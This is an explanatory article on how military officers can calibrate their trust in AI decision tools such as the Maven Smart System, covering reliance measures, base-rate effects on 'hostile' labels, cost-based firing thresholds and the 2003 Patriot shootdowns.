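# Calibrating trust in AI decision tools for military command and control

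## Command and control, and where AI tools enter it

Command and control, or C2, is the authority a commander holds over assigned forces, together with the people, procedures and systems through which the commander exercises it. Armed forces are now adding artificial intelligence to those systems to label objects in drone video, merge reports onto one map, propose plans and draft text. These decision tools inform or recommend a decision that a person remains responsible for making. Officers can err by following a tool's bad advice or by ignoring its good advice. They avoid both errors when they have calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how well the tool performs on the task and under the conditions at hand. How hard it is to calibrate trust depends a good deal on where in command and control the tool is used.

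### Commanders, staffs and echelons

The U.S. Army's manual on command and control, *ADP 6-0* (2019), defines the two terms separately. Command is the lawful authority that an individual, never a headquarters, holds over subordinates. Control is the regulation of forces in line with the commander's intent, and most of it is information work: collecting reports, storing them, sending them to whoever needs them and receiving feedback. AI tools enter on the control side. They cannot hold command, but nearly everything a commander reads before deciding can pass through them.

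Armies organize their units into levels called echelons. A battalion of several hundred soldiers answers to a brigade of a few thousand, the brigade to a division, and the division to a corps. Each has a headquarters staff of officers who gather information, work out options and write the commander's orders. Commanders rely heavily on their staffs. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, argue that military decisions have become too complex and fast-moving for one person to understand alone.

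A commander can also delegate authority to a deputy, a subordinate commander or a staff officer, who can then decide certain matters without asking. Under the Army's rules, the commander remains responsible for what subordinates do with that authority. The same applies, presumably with more force, to a commander who acts on a program's advice.

### Centralised command and mission command

Under centralised command, the higher headquarters decides both what its units will do and how. The units send reports to headquarters and receive detailed orders back. This keeps many units coordinated, but each has to wait for its orders.

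Mission command is the alternative that most Western armies profess. The superior sets an aim, a time frame and the resources, and the subordinate chooses the means. It descends from the Prussian *Auftragstaktik*, which reformers developed after Napoleon beat Prussia at Jena. The German army wrote it into its regulations in 1888, though historians disagree about how consistently German officers practised it. The rationale is that the officer on the spot usually sees more of the battle than the general does, and a plan made yesterday may not allow for a road that is blocked today. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, thought that a commander who kept intervening in person gained very little and wrecked his subordinates' work.

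In practice, commanders mix the two. The U.S. Army advises tighter control for an air assault or a river crossing, where units must coordinate to the minute, and looser control for a pursuit. It also tells commanders to keep assessing their subordinates' competence and to give more authority to those who have shown it. This is already a form of calibrated trust, but it is built over months of training together, and commanders have no such history with a new piece of software.

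A shared digital picture could help decentralize or centralize command. The Maven Smart System is an AI platform that puts many military data feeds on one map. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in a *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that it gives the same view to a forward-deployed operator and to the President. The operator can use that view to act without waiting for instructions, but senior leaders can also use it to instruct the operator.

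### One report, from sensor to order

In an invented but ordinary case, a brigade's drone films four trucks under some trees. Before any gun fires, the report goes through roughly these steps.

1. Detection. An analyst watching the video notices the trucks and notes the place and time.
2. Reporting. The analyst writes this up and sends it to the brigade's intelligence section.
3. Interpretation. The intelligence section compares the report with whatever else it has, perhaps a radio intercept and a satellite image from the morning, and judges that the trucks are probably supplying enemy artillery.
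4. Display. A symbol goes onto the common operating picture, the map that several headquarters share.
5. Options. The operations section works out with the artillery and logistics officers what the brigade could do: shell the trucks, follow them, or leave them alone. If only the division's guns can reach, the request goes up an echelon and joins a queue.
6. Review. Staff officers look for friendly troops and civilians nearby, and a military lawyer may advise on the law of war and the rules of engagement.
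7. Decision. The commander, or an officer with delegated authority, chooses.
8. Order. The staff writes the order and sends it to the unit that will carry it out.
9. Execution and assessment. The guns fire, the drone looks again, and a new report starts at the beginning.

For larger operations, Army units also hold briefings to discuss the order. Madison and colleagues describe two kinds. In a confirmation briefing, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent in their own words, and in a back briefing they explain in detail how they will carry out the mission. These briefings take time, but they catch misunderstandings. At Nasiriyah in Iraq in 2003, units relied on radio without such face-to-face briefings, and in the confusion an American A-10 aircraft attacked a Marine unit.

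Planning a whole operation takes longer still. The US Army's formal procedure has seven steps: receiving the mission, analysing it, developing courses of action, analysing them, comparing them, approving one and producing the order. A course of action is a candidate plan that states which forces do what, when and with what support. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) criticises this process as linear and slow, and calls for software to run several of the steps at once.

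Much of the delay has come from gathering data rather than analysing it. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, the programme behind the Maven Smart System, said in 2026 that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time getting the data together and 3 per cent analysing it. The figure is an offhand estimate from an interested party. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), quotes it alongside a description of analysts consulting printouts from terminals in different places.

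### Boyd's cycle

Soldiers' usual shorthand for this process comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot. In a series of briefings from the 1970s on, Boyd argued that anyone in a fight repeats four activities: observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Orienting means making sense of what one has observed in light of experience, training and expectation. In the truck example, detection and reporting belong to observing, interpretation and display belong to orienting, and the remaining steps are divided between deciding and acting.

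Boyd argued that a side that gets through the cycle faster changes the situation before its opponent has finished responding to the last one, so the opponent's actions fit the facts less and less well. Current doctrine and most of the case for buying AI reflect the same idea. Armed forces therefore try to shorten the decision cycle, the time from observing an event to carrying out an order in response. But Boyd gave orientation the most weight of the four stages, because it governs what people notice as well as what they decide. If a headquarters mistakes a farmer's trucks for an ammunition column, acting faster does not help it.

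### The Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in 2017 with the observation step. Analysts were spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video, according to Stanley, and the Pentagon wanted software to alert them when something of interest appeared. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. The data company Palantir took over as the main contractor.

Better detection was not enough, because analysts still had to move the results between eight disconnected screens and into PowerPoint. The Maven Smart System addresses this by putting nearly every step the truck report went through into one program. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, as CSIS recounts them, a user selects a target that the software has detected, sees which aircraft or weapons are nearby, compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result, all on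 one screen.

Use of Maven has grown very fast. It reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) cites a Pentagon official who put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. Between those two dates, US forces used it for targeting in the war with Iran. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every US combatant command had it by March, when the deputy defence secretary ordered that it become a programme of record, with a stable place in the budget. By September it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, quoted in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

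A new licence has made Maven available to every Marine Corps command, including the reserves, since 1 October 2026, according to Terrill (2026) in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. Marines also file their situation reports through a Maven application, which replaced a manual process. Because the platform carries these routine reports as well as drone imagery, an officer who distrusts it cannot simply stop using it.

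NATO's operational headquarters, Allied Command Operations, committed to Maven later, in April 2025, and planned to start using it within 30 days, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). The Joint Warfare Centre (2025), which directs NATO exercises from Stavanger in Norway, described it that August as the alliance's first AI-enabled warfighting command and control system. In March 2026 it was running at the supreme headquarters in Belgium and at Brunssum in the Netherlands, and Vice Admiral James Morley, deputy commander of the Norfolk headquarters that was next in line, told Janes that NATO was "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us".

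Three months later NATO declared that the system had reached full technical operational capability. The Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), dated 12 August, places the milestone on 22 June, as does Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, which draws on an earlier press release. Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* still described the capability as "initial" in late November, but NATO's own account is the better authority. The milestone was a technical one. NATO's communications agency confirmed that the software met all of Allied Command Operations' requirements, and a security board cleared it for the classified network, but neither finding concerns how well staffs use it. SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*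 reports more than 10,000 users, yet Colonel Arnel David, who runs NATO's Maven task force, told Forces News that a "frozen middle" of fellow officers would rather stick with PowerPoint.

### Four kinds of tool, and whether anyone can check them

Maven combines tools whose outputs differ too much for an officer to trust or distrust it as a whole. How much trust each tool requires depends on its checking time, the time a person needs to establish whether an output is sound. An officer hardly needs to trust a tool whose output can be checked in seconds, but has to rely entirely on trust if no check is possible before acting.

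Classifiers attach labels to objects. Maven's computer-vision software draws a yellow box around a possible target in live drone or satellite video, and a person can check the label by looking at the picture inside the box. CSIS notes that analysts remain responsible for this check. It is about as easy as checking military AI gets, but the picture may show that an object is a truck without showing whose it is. The software also draws no box around a vehicle it misses, so finding that vehicle means going through all the imagery again. An executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its pictures.

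Fusion tools combine many sources into the common picture. US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024. An officer can check any one symbol on the map by opening the reports behind it, which takes minutes if the links are good. Checking the whole map is harder. A column of vehicles reported by two sensors may appear as two columns, and a six-hour-old position may look current. Missing information is even harder to spot. NATO's version of Maven can tag images that a member country has supplied "not for targeting", which keeps them off the targeting screens. This is a sensible safeguard, but a targeting officer cannot tell from the screen what has been withheld.

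Course-of-action generators propose what to do, and they vary in scope. Maven does a narrow version of this task. It ranks the aircraft that could make a given strike, and a staff officer can verify the distances and fuel with a calculator. McDowell and colleagues imagine a much broader suite, with which commanders and staffs at higher echelons would develop and analyse hundreds of friendly and enemy plans, each with an estimated probability of success. Their paper sets out a vision, but the Pentagon's purchases have been moving towards it. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists Thunderforge, a March 2025 contract under which Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft supply language-model agents for wargaming and theatre-level planning, with pilots in the Indo-Pacific and European commands. A staff can check whether a plan from such a tool is feasible, for example whether the bridge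 will bear the tanks and the ammunition will last, but it cannot check beforehand that the plan will work, because that depends on what the enemy does.

Language-model assistants and agents answer questions, summarise documents and carry out chains of small tasks. Maven has one tool for querying documents that users upload and another that provides interactive assistants with access to an organisation's own information. The time needed to check the output varies more than for any other kind of tool. An officer can compare a quotation with its source in seconds, but checking a summary of a ten-page document means reading the ten pages. A former Maven technology chief has described language models processing thousands of detections and finding patterns across time, and an analyst would have to redo the work to check one of those patterns. Agents are harder to check because they also take steps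 of their own. A person who sees only the finished product needs a log of those steps, and needs to read it before the agent takes one that can't be undone. The Pentagon had deployed over 60,000 agents through GenAI.mil, its general AI service, by May 2026.

The model behind an assistant can also change. Anthropic's Claude was providing Maven's language functions when the company fell out with the Pentagon in 2026 over limits on the model's use. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months, and DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon was poised to move all its classified AI work away from Anthropic by October. NATO's version of Maven already accepts several models, including models from Mistral AI and Meta. An officer who has spent a year learning where the assistant tends to go wrong may therefore find that it makes different mistakes, even though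 the interface looks the same.

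## What calibrated trust is and how it is measured

Trustworthiness is how well a tool does a given job under given conditions. Trust is an officer's attitude towards the tool, an expectation that it will help when the outcome is uncertain and something is at risk. Reliance is what the officer does with the tool's output. An officer whose familiar assistant now runs on a different model still has the trust they built up using the old one. That trust may be too high for the new model, too low, or by luck about right, and the officer's behaviour won't necessarily show which.

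### When trust and reliance come apart

How much an officer relies on a tool can differ from how much they trust it. Suppose a captain in an air defence headquarters has little trust in the software that labels radar tracks, because it got two of them wrong last week. A new track appears labelled "hostile". The captain has forty seconds, no second sensor and nobody to ask, so accepts the label. Anyone reading the log afterwards would see that the captain relied on the tool, and would probably attribute this to trust. A lieutenant on the next shift thinks the software is excellent but leaves it switched off, because setting it up takes longer than identifying a track by hand.

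*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose definition of trust is still among the most cited, can account for both officers' behaviour. Lee and See drew on the idea from social psychology that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. They treated trust as the attitude. Workload, lack of time, the effort of engaging the machine and confidence in one's own ability can all keep behaviour from matching trust. One of their examples is the lieutenant's situation, in which operators sometimes trust an automated system and intend to use it but never find the time to engage it.

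Cases like the captain's occur outside the military too. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), a study of students based on interviews and think-aloud sessions, found that they used AI heavily despite having little trust in its answers. They trusted human experts more but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. Interviews can't show how common this is, but a junior staff officer might similarly prefer to ask a chatbot a basic question than ask a colonel.

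People's trust in a system can also fail to match its trustworthiness. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what a system is actually like from how people perceive it. Engineers can build safe and reliable software, but they cannot make people trust it, because people infer trustworthiness from whatever cues they have, some of which are irrelevant.

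Lee and See sorted the useful cues into three kinds. Performance is what the tool does and how often it has worked. Process is how it works and whether its method suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether they had the present use in mind. An officer who knows only that a track classifier has been right so far cannot tell whether it will correctly classify a type of drone that came into service last month. Knowing what data the developers trained it on would help. Lee and See also thought that trust based on several kinds of cue would be more stable than trust based on only one, which would explain why people sometimes stop trusting a machine after a single failure and sometimes keep trusting it after a dozen.

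### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See say calibration can fail through overtrust, which tends to lead to misuse, or distrust, which tends to leave a good tool unused. Trust that matches capability on average is not enough, so they added resolution, which is how much trust changes when capability changes. A staff officer who treats every tool in the headquarters as about 80 per cent reliable, when they range from 60 to 100, is right on average but will follow the worst tool too often and double-check the best one unnecessarily.

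Specificity is how closely trust is matched to a particular function, time and situation. Functional specificity means that a person trusts each function according to its own record. Someone whose trust has little functional specificity will trust the Maven Smart System as a whole instead of judging its vehicle detector and its document assistant separately. Temporal specificity means that trust changes as the system's performance changes over time and between situations. A classifier that did well over desert in clear weather should be trusted less over a foggy town, and may also need to be trusted less on the day after an update.

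Military use makes all of this harder, partly because AI tools rely on each other's output. In *Trusting machine intelligence*, Mayer (2023) divides military AI into data analysis, autonomous systems and decision support, and expects the harm from badly calibrated trust to increase in that order. A commander who accepts an AI-supported plan is also trusting the software that processed the sensor data behind it. If an analyst trusts that software too much, its errors can reach the commander in a recommendation that looks certain.

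One experiment suggests that a low level of trust is a poor substitute for a calibrated one, so staffing headquarters with sceptics may not be the answer. In the 1993 experiment, which Lee and See report, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4 per cent of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, against 18.7 per cent for people who scored low. Lee and See tentatively suggested that people who trust readily may also be better at adjusting their trust, but one surprising experiment doesn't establish that.

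### The four outcomes of advice

Whatever an officer's attitude, each piece of advice from a tool is right or wrong, and the officer either follows it or doesn't.

| | Officer follows it | Officer rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

How often people follow a tool's recommendations doesn't show whether they follow the right ones. Suppose two officers each receive 100 yes-or-no recommendations from a tool that is right 80 times, and each follows 80 and rejects 20. The first follows all 80 correct recommendations and rejects the 20 wrong ones, making 100 correct decisions. The second follows 60 correct recommendations and all 20 wrong ones, and rejects the other 20 correct ones. That officer makes 60 correct decisions, fewer than the 80 that would have come from accepting every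 recommendation.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should. Eight reported the agreement fraction, the share of decisions in which the person agrees with the AI, and eight reported the switch fraction, how often people change their answer after seeing the advice. Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was correct.

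Even the table above has a gap. If an officer already thought the track was hostile and the tool then labels it hostile, the officer's agreement tells us nothing about reliance. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, therefore follow an earlier scheme by Schemmer and colleagues that records a person's answer before the advice as well as after it, and counts only the cases where one of the two was right and the other wrong. This gives two ratios, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also uses:

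Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers that the person corrected on good advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met good advice

Relative self-reliance = right first answers that the person kept against bad advice ÷ all right first answers that met bad advice

A perfect user would score 100 per cent on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Suppose an analyst's first answer conflicts with the tool's in 30 cases, and the tool is right in 20 of them and the analyst in the other 10. If the analyst switches to the tool's answer in 15 of the 20 and in 4 of the 10, relative AI reliance is 75 per cent (15 of 20) and relative self-reliance is 60 per cent (6 of 10). The switch fraction, 19 out of 30, does not separate the 15 correct switches from the 4 mistaken ones.

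Estimates need a looser rule, because a wrong answer can still be an improvement. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which tests ways of improving people's reliance on language models, counts switching to a more accurate number as good reliance. If an enemy unit has 100 vehicles, an intelligence officer who guessed 200 should switch to the tool's estimate of 120.

A more basic problem with scoring advice as simply right or wrong is that the score can penalise people for good decisions. Suppose that when an officer and a tool disagree, the tool is right nine times in ten, and the officer has no way to tell when it is wrong. The best policy is to follow the tool every time. Each resulting error will count as over-reliance, even though relying on the tool less would have produced more errors. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found this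 contradiction in several experiments. People with AI advice did worse than the AI would have done alone, which suggests they relied on it too little, but most of their losses came from accepting its wrong answers, which the usual definition treats as relying on it too much.

Their solution is to compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person takes the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own. They then calculate three expected scores:

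- R, the best score anyone could get by choosing between the two recommendations with the information available.
- Rm, the best score anyone could get while following the AI exactly as often as the real person did.
- B, the real person's score.

The difference R − Rm is reliance loss, the performance lost by following the AI too often or too seldom, and Rm − B is discrimination loss, the performance lost by following it on the wrong occasions. To compare experiments, Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the most that combining person and AI could add over the better of the two alone. Suppose all 100 recommendations in the earlier example had contradicted the officers' own first answers, and the officers had had the information to tell good recommendations from bad. The weaker officer's reliance loss would then be zero, since 80 was the right number to follow. The entire shortfall of 40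 decisions would be discrimination loss, so telling that officer that the tool is 80 per cent accurate would not help.

These measures are clearly better than counting agreement, but they are hard to use in a headquarters. Officers must commit to an answer before seeing the tool's, which takes some of the time the tool is supposed to save, and somebody must find out later which answer was right. The laboratory evidence also comes mostly from people other than officers. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments used lay participants, and seven used a simulated AI.

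### Asking people and watching them

The simplest way to measure trust is with a questionnaire. The widely used Checklist for Trust between People and Automation has people rate twelve statements, such as "The system is reliable", on a seven-point scale. Twelve items are a lot for a busy operator. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent use of generative AI, reports that McGrath and colleagues validated a twelve-item trust scale for modern AI and also shortened it to three items. Scores on both versions changed when the researchers varied how trustworthy the system was. The short version also predicted whether people intended to rely on the system, which in Lee and See's chain is the step before actually relying on it.

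The alternative is to record what people do. Software can log how often users accept or override a recommendation and how long they hesitate, without interrupting them. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a guide to these methods, rates some behaviours as more telling than others. Handing a task to the machine unprompted is more telling than leaving the machine running, because it means accepting some risk, whereas someone who leaves the machine running may not be thinking about it.

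It also matters which of a machine's outputs people accept. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* separately measures how often screeners confirm a machine's "target present" reports and how often they accept its "target absent" reports. The same split would suit the air defence captain, who might reasonably trust the labels "hostile" and "not hostile" to quite different degrees.

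The trust people report in questionnaires often does not match their behaviour. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the studies that correlated trust with dependence and found that the correlation across people was, on average, quite low, so people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. Results vary a good deal between studies. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites one study that found a strong relationship and others that found large gaps. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment with conversational AI, trust in the system's competence was the only dimension of trust that predicted whether people followed it, and the effect was modest.

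The most relevant test for armed forces is a small simulator study, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025). In it, 17 US Army aviators had to track a target, manage resources, monitor systems and handle communications at the same time. They could hand any task to automation whenever they liked, and a prompt suggested doing so when their performance slipped. Each aviator did four trials of about five minutes, two with automation that was 70 per cent reliable and two with automation that was 90 per cent reliable. They filled in a questionnaire on their general readiness to trust technology before the trials, and the twelve-item checklist after each one.

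Neither questionnaire predicted how much the aviators used the automation in the laboratory, but the busier they felt, the more likely they were to accept a prompt. They also used the automation about as much when it was 70 per cent reliable as when it was 90 per cent reliable, which looks like poor resolution, at least in their behaviour.

Seventeen people are too few to rule out a moderate link between trust and use, and five minutes may be too short to notice a change in reliability. Using the automation also raised scores overall, so the steady use may not have been a mistake. Still, the study and the larger literature that Patton and Wickens reviewed give armies reason to be wary of judging a new tool by a satisfaction survey. Surveys measure what people think of a tool, and logs record what they do with it. To tell whether trust is calibrated, someone must also compare these results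 with how well the tool performs, because high trust is warranted only if the tool is good.

### What a "hostile" label is worth

Unfortunately "how well the tool performs" is not a single number either. Suppose a tool detects 95 per cent of hostile aircraft and wrongly flags 5 per cent of all others. Most people would call it 95 per cent accurate, and they would be right. Now suppose that 2 per cent of the tracks on the radar are hostile. Of every 1,000 tracks, 20 are hostile and the tool flags 19 of them. The other 980 are airliners, friendly jets and so on, and the tool flags 49 of those. That makes 68 "hostile" labels, of which 19 are correct:

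(0.95 × 0.02) ÷ (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) = 0.019 ÷ 0.068 ≈ 28 per cent

An officer who believes the label 95 per cent of the time is badly overtrusting it, even though the manufacturer's figures are accurate. Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect, in which people attend to the test and forget how rare its target is. Von Felten and colleagues cite the standard example of breast cancer screening, where 1 per cent of the women screened have cancer, and the test catches 80 per cent of cancers and correctly clears 90 per cent of healthy women. Only about 7 per cent of the women who test positive have cancer, but doctors often put the figure at 80 per cent.

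The share of hostile tracks can change overnight, and the value of each label changes with it, though nobody has touched the software.

| Share of tracks that are hostile | "Hostile" labels that are right | "Not hostile" labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 28% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 68% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 89% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 95% | 5% |

As the "hostile" label becomes more believable, the "not hostile" label becomes less so. On a peacetime patrol, an officer should doubt "hostile" labels and can nearly always believe "not hostile" ones. On the first night of a war, "hostile" labels deserve much more belief, and one in twenty aircraft labeled "not hostile" may be a bomber. In practice, temporal and functional specificity mean adjusting trust in each label separately as the situation changes.

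It also suggests a problem with training. An exercise in which only 2 per cent of the aircraft were hostile would be dull, so organisers have good reason to include more. Officers who practise with half the tracks hostile will learn, correctly for that exercise, that the "hostile" label is right 95 per cent of the time. If they trust the label as much on a quiet border, where few aircraft are hostile, most of the alarms they believe will be false.

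Training a tool on skewed data can also mislead its users. Von Felten and colleagues had 46 people diagnose fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever, with advice from an AI. One version of the AI was trained on balanced data and the other on data with too many dengue cases. With the balanced version, people got better over time at telling when to rely on the advice, but the skewed version disrupted this ability. The participants were members of the public working online, so the size of the effect may differ for trained officers.

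### How sure is sure enough

Knowing that a label is right 28 per cent of the time does not settle what to do about it. That depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the track is hostile, C_wrong the cost of shooting down an aircraft that isn't, and C_missed the cost of letting a hostile one through. Shooting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_wrong, and holding fire has an expected cost of p × C_missed. Shooting is the better choice when

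(1 − p) × C_wrong < p × C_missed

which rearranges to

p > C_wrong ÷ (C_wrong + C_missed)

Computer scientists use the same rule to make classifiers account for unequal penalties, and *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* covers the general problem. If a commander judges a wrongful strike nine times as bad as a miss, the threshold for firing is 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 90 per cent. A hostile label that is right 28 per cent of the time is far below that. Even if 30 per cent of tracks were hostile, the label would be right 89 per cent of the time, just under the threshold. The share of hostile tracks would have to reach about 32 per cent before the label alone justified firing.

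If a second tool with the same error rates also flags the track, and its errors are independent of the first tool's, the probability at the 2 per cent base rate rises from 28 to 88 per cent. The second label adds little if both tools read the same radar return, because they will tend to make the same mistakes.

Different actions also have different thresholds. Pointing a camera at the track takes almost no effort, so if missing a hostile aircraft is twenty times as bad as wasting a look, the threshold is 1 ÷ 21, or just under 5 per cent. The same label can easily justify a look even when it is far too weak to justify a missile. The officer therefore needs to ask whether to trust the tool enough for the particular action being considered.

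The rule allows only two options and assumes that correct decisions have no downside. It also needs someone to decide how many missed bombers are as bad as one airliner shot down by mistake, which is a moral and political judgement that no software can supply. Following the rule does not by itself satisfy the law of war, which separately requires attackers to confirm that a target is a military objective, weigh harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. But legal scholars have reached a similar view about certainty. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* argues that a single threshold for the required certainty does not reflect how armed forces actually choose targets.

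### A model's confidence and a user's trust

Many tools display a confidence score next to the label, and it is tempting to compare that score directly with the threshold. This works only if the model's scores are calibrated in the statistical sense: of all the tracks that it scores at 90 per cent, 90 per cent must turn out to be hostile. The documentation of scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, attaches this condition to its own worked example and adds that the data must be representative and plentiful. (The example also illustrates how easily people slip here. With one error five times as costly as the other, it gives the threshold as 1/5, when the formula gives 1/6.)

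Representative data is hard to get in war. If developers calibrated the aircraft tool on a test set in which half the tracks were hostile, it would give its "hostile" labels a score of 95 per cent, which would be accurate for that test set. Over the quiet border, the screen would still show 95 per cent, but only 28 per cent of the labels would be right.

A user can trust a well-calibrated model too much or too little, because they may ignore or misread its score. Raees and Papangelis include displaying the AI's uncertainty among the measures that had no effect on appropriate reliance, though they cite only one study for this. A user can also have calibrated trust in a badly calibrated model. An officer who has learned that when this screen shows "95 per cent", the true chance on this border is roughly one in four, is safer than a colleague who has a better model but doesn't know what its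 numbers mean.

This calculation also assumes that a label is eventually right or wrong. That isn't true of plans, so one proposal is to judge a planning tool by its fit with the task instead of its reliability.

### Whether "trust" is the right word

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to speak of trusting AI. Everett and colleagues quote one who calls trust in AI "conceptual nonsense" and others who hold that "people trust people, not technology". On this view, to trust someone is to count on that person's good will or sense of obligation, and to feel betrayed if it fails. Software has neither, so a soldier should think of a classifier like a rifle, as something to rely on but not to trust. Balis and O’Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, a study of future command for the British think tank RUSI, note another version of the argument, that engineers can build AI so that people remain accountable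 for it, which makes trusting the AI itself unnecessary.

The objection is strong in a military setting, because a commander who says "I trusted the system" after a wrongful strike comes close to sharing the blame with it, when the commander alone is responsible. Trust questionnaires also correlate only weakly with behaviour, so armies could measure reliance instead of trust.

Balis and O'Neill reply with a narrower definition, in which trusting AI means having certain expectations about its performance without assuming that it has any motive. Lee and See's definition also works without assuming a motive, and this is the sense of trust that matters for calibration. Everett and colleagues add that, whatever philosophers decide, people do treat AI as something they can trust. They cite a study whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". If officers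 judge software the way they judge colleagues, including being impressed by a confident manner, anyone who wants to correct their reliance on it needs to know that.

The better reason to keep the concept of trust is that reliance alone doesn't show why someone followed the tool. The captain who followed the "hostile" label against his or her own judgement would leave the same log entry as one who believed it. The reluctant captain needs more time or a second sensor, but the convinced one would probably go on following the label however much time there was, and needs to see the tool's record at the present base rate.

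## Relying too much and relying too little

In March 2003 an American air defence crew in Kuwait, with little time to decide, trusted a mistaken "hostile" label and killed two British airmen. This is an example of automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two forms of it: errors of commission, in which people follow a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine didn't alert them. Time pressure makes both more likely, but they also happen without it. One of the paper's examples is the UK Post Office, whose faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. People there found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were stealing than that the software was faulty.

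Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the mistake of rejecting a machine's advice when it is better than the alternative. Writers on military AI tend to illustrate automation bias with the Patriot missile system, and some illustrate aversion with the cruiser USS Vincennes. The Vincennes is a poor example of aversion, but Patriot is a fairly good example of automation bias, although the Army deserves more of the blame than the crews it trained.

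### The Patriot shootdowns

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and missile launchers. Its computer classifies each object the radar tracks, using clues such as the object's flight path and whether it answers an IFF ("identification friend or foe") signal, to which friendly aircraft reply automatically. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

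Late on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The Patriot crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, got no reply and fired. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), they had about a minute to decide and complied with their rules of engagement.

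Several things had gone wrong before that minute began. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to cover those from all over the world, and a Tornado starting its descent met them. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF had failed, most likely because it lost power, and its crew got no cockpit warning. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. As a result, the battery's crew had a poor picture of which friendly aircraft were nearby.

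Broad criteria bring back the base-rate problem wherever friendly aircraft far outnumber enemy missiles. The crew's training had not prepared them for this. The Army had taught its Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and had concentrated on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

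The other shootdown came after commanders had tried to add a safeguard. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes it from the viewpoint of an Army psychologist who had worked on the system for more than 35 years. Commanders put the launchers on standby to allow a second look before any launch, but left the system in automatic mode. Then radar interference produced a false track, which the computer classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires at whatever the system has classified as a target, and the first available one fired. The interceptor shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. Hawley thinks the interceptor's own seeker looked for a ballistic missile, found none, and locked on to the aircraft because it happened to be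 nearby.

This doesn't fit the description of automation bias well, because the director had not yet decided to believe the track. The director either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot what that mode would do. Officers need to know what a tool will do next as well as how often it is right. A log of accepted and rejected advice would not show that this director didn't know what the batteries would do next.

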